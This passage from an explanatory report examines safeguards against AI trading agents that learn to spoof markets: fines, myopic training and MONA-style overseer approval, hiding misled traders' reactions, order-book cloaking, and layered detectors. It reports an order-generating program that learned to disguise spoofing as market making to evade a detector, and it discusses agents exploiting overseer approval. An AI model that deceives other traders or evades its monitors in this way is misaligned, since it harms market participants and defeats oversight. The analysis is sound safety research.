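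In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used a very simple model to work out how large a penalty has to be to deter manipulation. A trader in a rising market wants to build a portfolio of two contracts. The model represents the trader's progress as moves on a small grid, where a blocked square stands for a contract that nobody will sell. The trader can go around the block honestly or use a manipulative action to move it out of the way. From one position, the honest route to the target takes four moves and the manipulative route takes two.

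When every move cost 1, manipulation was among the best choices in most positions. When manipulative moves cost 4.53, only honest moves were optimal.

The published figures don't explain where 4.53 comes from, but it fits a trader that earns 1 per step for ever after reaching the target. With their discount factor of 0.95, reaching the target is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. If c is the cost of a manipulative move, the two routes are worth

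honest: −1 − 0.95 − 0.95² − 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ × 20 = 12.58
manipulative: −c − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20 = 17.10 − c

Honesty is better once c is above 4.52. An ordinary move costs 1, so the fine has to be at least 3.52 if the trader pays it every time. If regulators caught one manipulative move in 50, the fine would have to be about 176.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also made manipulation less reliable, so that it moved the block only half the time or one time in ten. Manipulative actions were still among the best choices in several positions. In most of these, an honest action was just as good, so even a small fine for manipulation would have made the honest action the better choice.

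Fines are harder to use on a learning agent. A fine that arrives a year later never affects the agent's Q-values, and if only one spoof in 50 is fined, the agent may never be fined during training. The developer would have to subtract the expected fine from the reward for each spoof. That is easy in this model because every manipulative action is labelled. In Byrd's market no single action is manipulative, so the developer would again have to rely on a detector. Legal penalties may work mainly by giving firms a reason to use the other methods.

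### Training agents to be short-sighted

An agent with a discount factor of zero would have no reason to place spoof bids, because they earn nothing until the later sale. Any charge for placing orders would discourage it from placing them.

The same reasoning applies to the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model. A one-unit bid and a large bid have the same immediate payoff, and the large one is better only because of how it changes the next step. An agent that ignored the next step would have no reason to prefer either bid, so it might still choose the large one at random. (Their theorem does not cover such an agent, because it assumes that the agent gives some weight to the future.) A small charge that rose with the size of an order would make the agent prefer the one-unit bid.

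The drawback is that the agent also stops making legitimate plans. With the Apple figures used earlier and λ at 0.01 cents, a short-sighted market maker would go on bidding in a sell-heavy book until it held 11 shares, because it would ignore the penalties it would incur at later steps. Byrd's agent would do even worse. It received its reward only when it sold, so with a discount factor of zero it would have no reason to buy anything. A short-sighted agent also couldn't learn to spread a large purchase over a day to get a better average price.

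Short-sightedness also protects only against plans that take more than one step. If a developer defined a single action as "trade for the next five minutes", the agent could place, exploit and cancel its bids within that action and receive the whole profit as an immediate reward.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to recover some of the lost planning. The agent still maximises only its reward for the current step, but that reward now has two parts:

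reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. An overseer might approve of buying ABC shares cheaply, which would give the agent a reason to buy before it had made any profit. The same overseer would see no legitimate purpose in a bid for 4,000 shares from an agent that was about to sell. If the bid led to a profitable sale, none of that profit would be credited to the bid.

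The agent therefore has no reason to learn a multi-step plan whose value the overseer cannot see. It can still exploit mistakes in the overseer's approval, but *MONA* treats this one-step problem as the easier of the two. However, one reason to use reinforcement learning in trading is to find strategies that people have not thought of, and a firm would have to give up many of these.

Speed is another difficulty, because no person can assess every order a fast trading program sends. The firm could train a second program to give the approval, but if that program learned from past profits, it would learn to approve of large bids, since profitable sales tended to follow them.

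### Ignoring profits from misled traders

A more selective approach would let the agent plan ahead but give it no credit for profits that depend on other people's false beliefs. Ward and colleagues proposed objectives of this kind alongside their causal definition of deception. Sahbane and colleagues tried one in two small games, and it stopped their agent from deceiving its opponent. They had more success replacing a deceptive policy with a safe one, which usually gave the agent a higher reward.

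The developer could calculate a trading agent's reward as though other traders had never seen the agent's waiting bids, without having to decide which orders look like spoofing. The ABC spoofer's reward would then be −$4, the same as for selling immediately, instead of $8. In a simulated market, the developer can do this by hiding the agent's bids from the book-reading traders throughout training.

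This removes too much, though. A genuine buyer's visible bid can attract sellers, and an agent trained this way would never learn to use one for that purpose. In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, with price reactions based on Microsoft data, a patient, honest market maker benefited more from other traders' reactions than any of the manipulative strategies did.

The agent would also fail to learn that showing demand can be expensive. If it really wanted 4,000 ABC shares, it might bid for them all at once, because in training nobody raised their prices in response. To avoid both problems, the developer would have to remove only the reactions that rest on false beliefs, which requires knowing which bids are genuine, the problem the developer started with.

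A firm cannot easily use this method on an agent that learns in a live market, because the firm cannot observe what would have happened if other traders had not seen an order. An agent with no incentive to mislead may still mislead other traders by accident. For example, if the exchange paid it to display large bids, it would place them for the payment, and other traders would still misread them.

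### Hiding part of the order book

An exchange could change what traders see instead of changing the agent. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman's *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* proposed hiding the best few prices on each side of the order book. If an exchange hid one level of the original ABC book, traders would see bids from $9.99 down and offers from $10.03 up. A spoofer that wanted visible bids safely behind someone else's would have to place them at $9.98. Orders further from the best price have less influence, and the spoofer could no longer see how many shares were ahead of its own.

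The simulated market contained 64 ordinary traders and one that bought low, sold high and could spoof in between. Wang and colleagues hid zero, one, two or four price levels of the order book in markets with small, medium or large shocks to the asset's value. They then looked for equilibria among all the traders, including the potential spoofer.

Hiding part of the book made spoofing less common in most cases and eliminated it in some. It also made the remaining spoofs less effective. In the markets with small and medium shocks, ordinary traders were better off with one or two levels hidden than with the full book visible. They were worse off in the market with large shocks, because prices changed so quickly that hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible.

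Four hidden levels could be too many even when nobody was spoofing, because far fewer traders then found it worthwhile to read the book, and their total gains from trading fell. An exchange would therefore have to choose the number of hidden levels to suit the market, and might need to change it if volatility rose.

A spoofer can use small test orders to find the hidden prices. In the simulations this could raise its profit, but only with repeated attempts. More attempts made it more likely that somebody would fill a test order, and in a real market they would also attract attention. Wang and colleagues concluded that the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

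Hiding the best prices would also block the spoof that Cartea and colleagues modelled, because other traders would not see the agent's large order at the best bid or best ask. Their theorem would no longer apply, although an agent might still profit from placing large orders further from the best prices.

### Narrower spreads and deeper markets

Narrower spreads also make spoofing less attractive in that model, and exchanges have some control over them. The average spread in Cisco shares was almost exactly one minimum price step, so a smaller step would probably have narrowed it. No exchange could eliminate the spread, because market makers need it to cover the cost of holding inventory and their losses to better-informed traders.

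A smaller price step could also make spoofing easier by dividing the waiting orders among more prices. In the Nasdaq data, stocks whose spreads were wider than one step had much shorter queues. About 115 Microsoft shares were waiting at each of the best prices, compared with about 2,100 Cisco shares. To make an average book buy-heavy, a spoofer would have needed to bid for roughly 120 Microsoft shares or 2,000 Cisco shares. Microsoft shares cost several times as much, so the difference in dollar value is smaller. The two companies also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show what would happen if an exchange changed the price step for one of them.

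Longer queues protect a market because each false order changes the imbalance less. With 1,000 ABC shares waiting on each side, a bid for 4,000 more raises the imbalance to 0.67. With 10,000 on each side, the same bid raises it to only 0.17. The spoofer would need to bid for 40,000 shares to get the original effect, and would lose far more if somebody filled the order. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that an active market maker makes spoofing less profitable.

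Liquidity, a ready supply of orders to trade against, is expensive to provide and tends to be scarce when prices move fast. Some of the other safeguards would reduce it, especially cancellation fees and tight limits on order size. Market makers, who supply liquidity, can also spoof, as the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model learns to do.

### Supervision in layers

Because every safeguard has gaps, a firm or regulator might combine several. In *The Agentic Regulator*, published in December 2025, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd use spoofing to illustrate the four layers of oversight described earlier. The module beside each trading agent would be a spoofing detector like Byrd's, and the firm would run a broader detector on all its agents' orders to find spoofs split among several agents. Regulators would also look for side effects such as higher volatility and refer persistent cases to human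 investigators.

Kurshan and colleagues assembled this case study from earlier experiments on separate parts of the system. They did not build or test the system itself, although the paper's abstract presents the case study as showing how the layers isolate harmful behaviour in real time. One of the experiments was Byrd's guided training. In another, a program that generated orders had learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, and training it against a detector eventually turned it into an honest market maker. These experiments suggest that individual parts can work, but not that the layers would work together.

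Adding detectors can increase false alarms against honest traders. Nandi and colleagues compared three detectors, and the best caught every manipulative strategy in the test but wrongly flagged an honest market maker in 15 of 100 sessions. Using all three together raised the false alarms to 23 without catching anything more. The best detector had been trained on strategies of the same type as those in the test, so the others might have added more against unfamiliar ones.

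The layer closest to the agent would intervene within milliseconds, which could be too slow. The messages of Byrd's agent reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, about 1/30,000 of a millisecond, so a module that needed even one millisecond would act too late to stop an order. It would have to hold each order while checking it, and the firm would lose much of its speed.

The regulators' layer would use anonymised and aggregated data to protect each firm's secrets. But if one firm placed the misleading bids and another sold the shares, the regulator would have to connect the two sets of orders. The data would therefore need to keep a consistent label for each trader and the exact time of each order. The more of this detail firms had to share, the easier it would be to work out their strategies.
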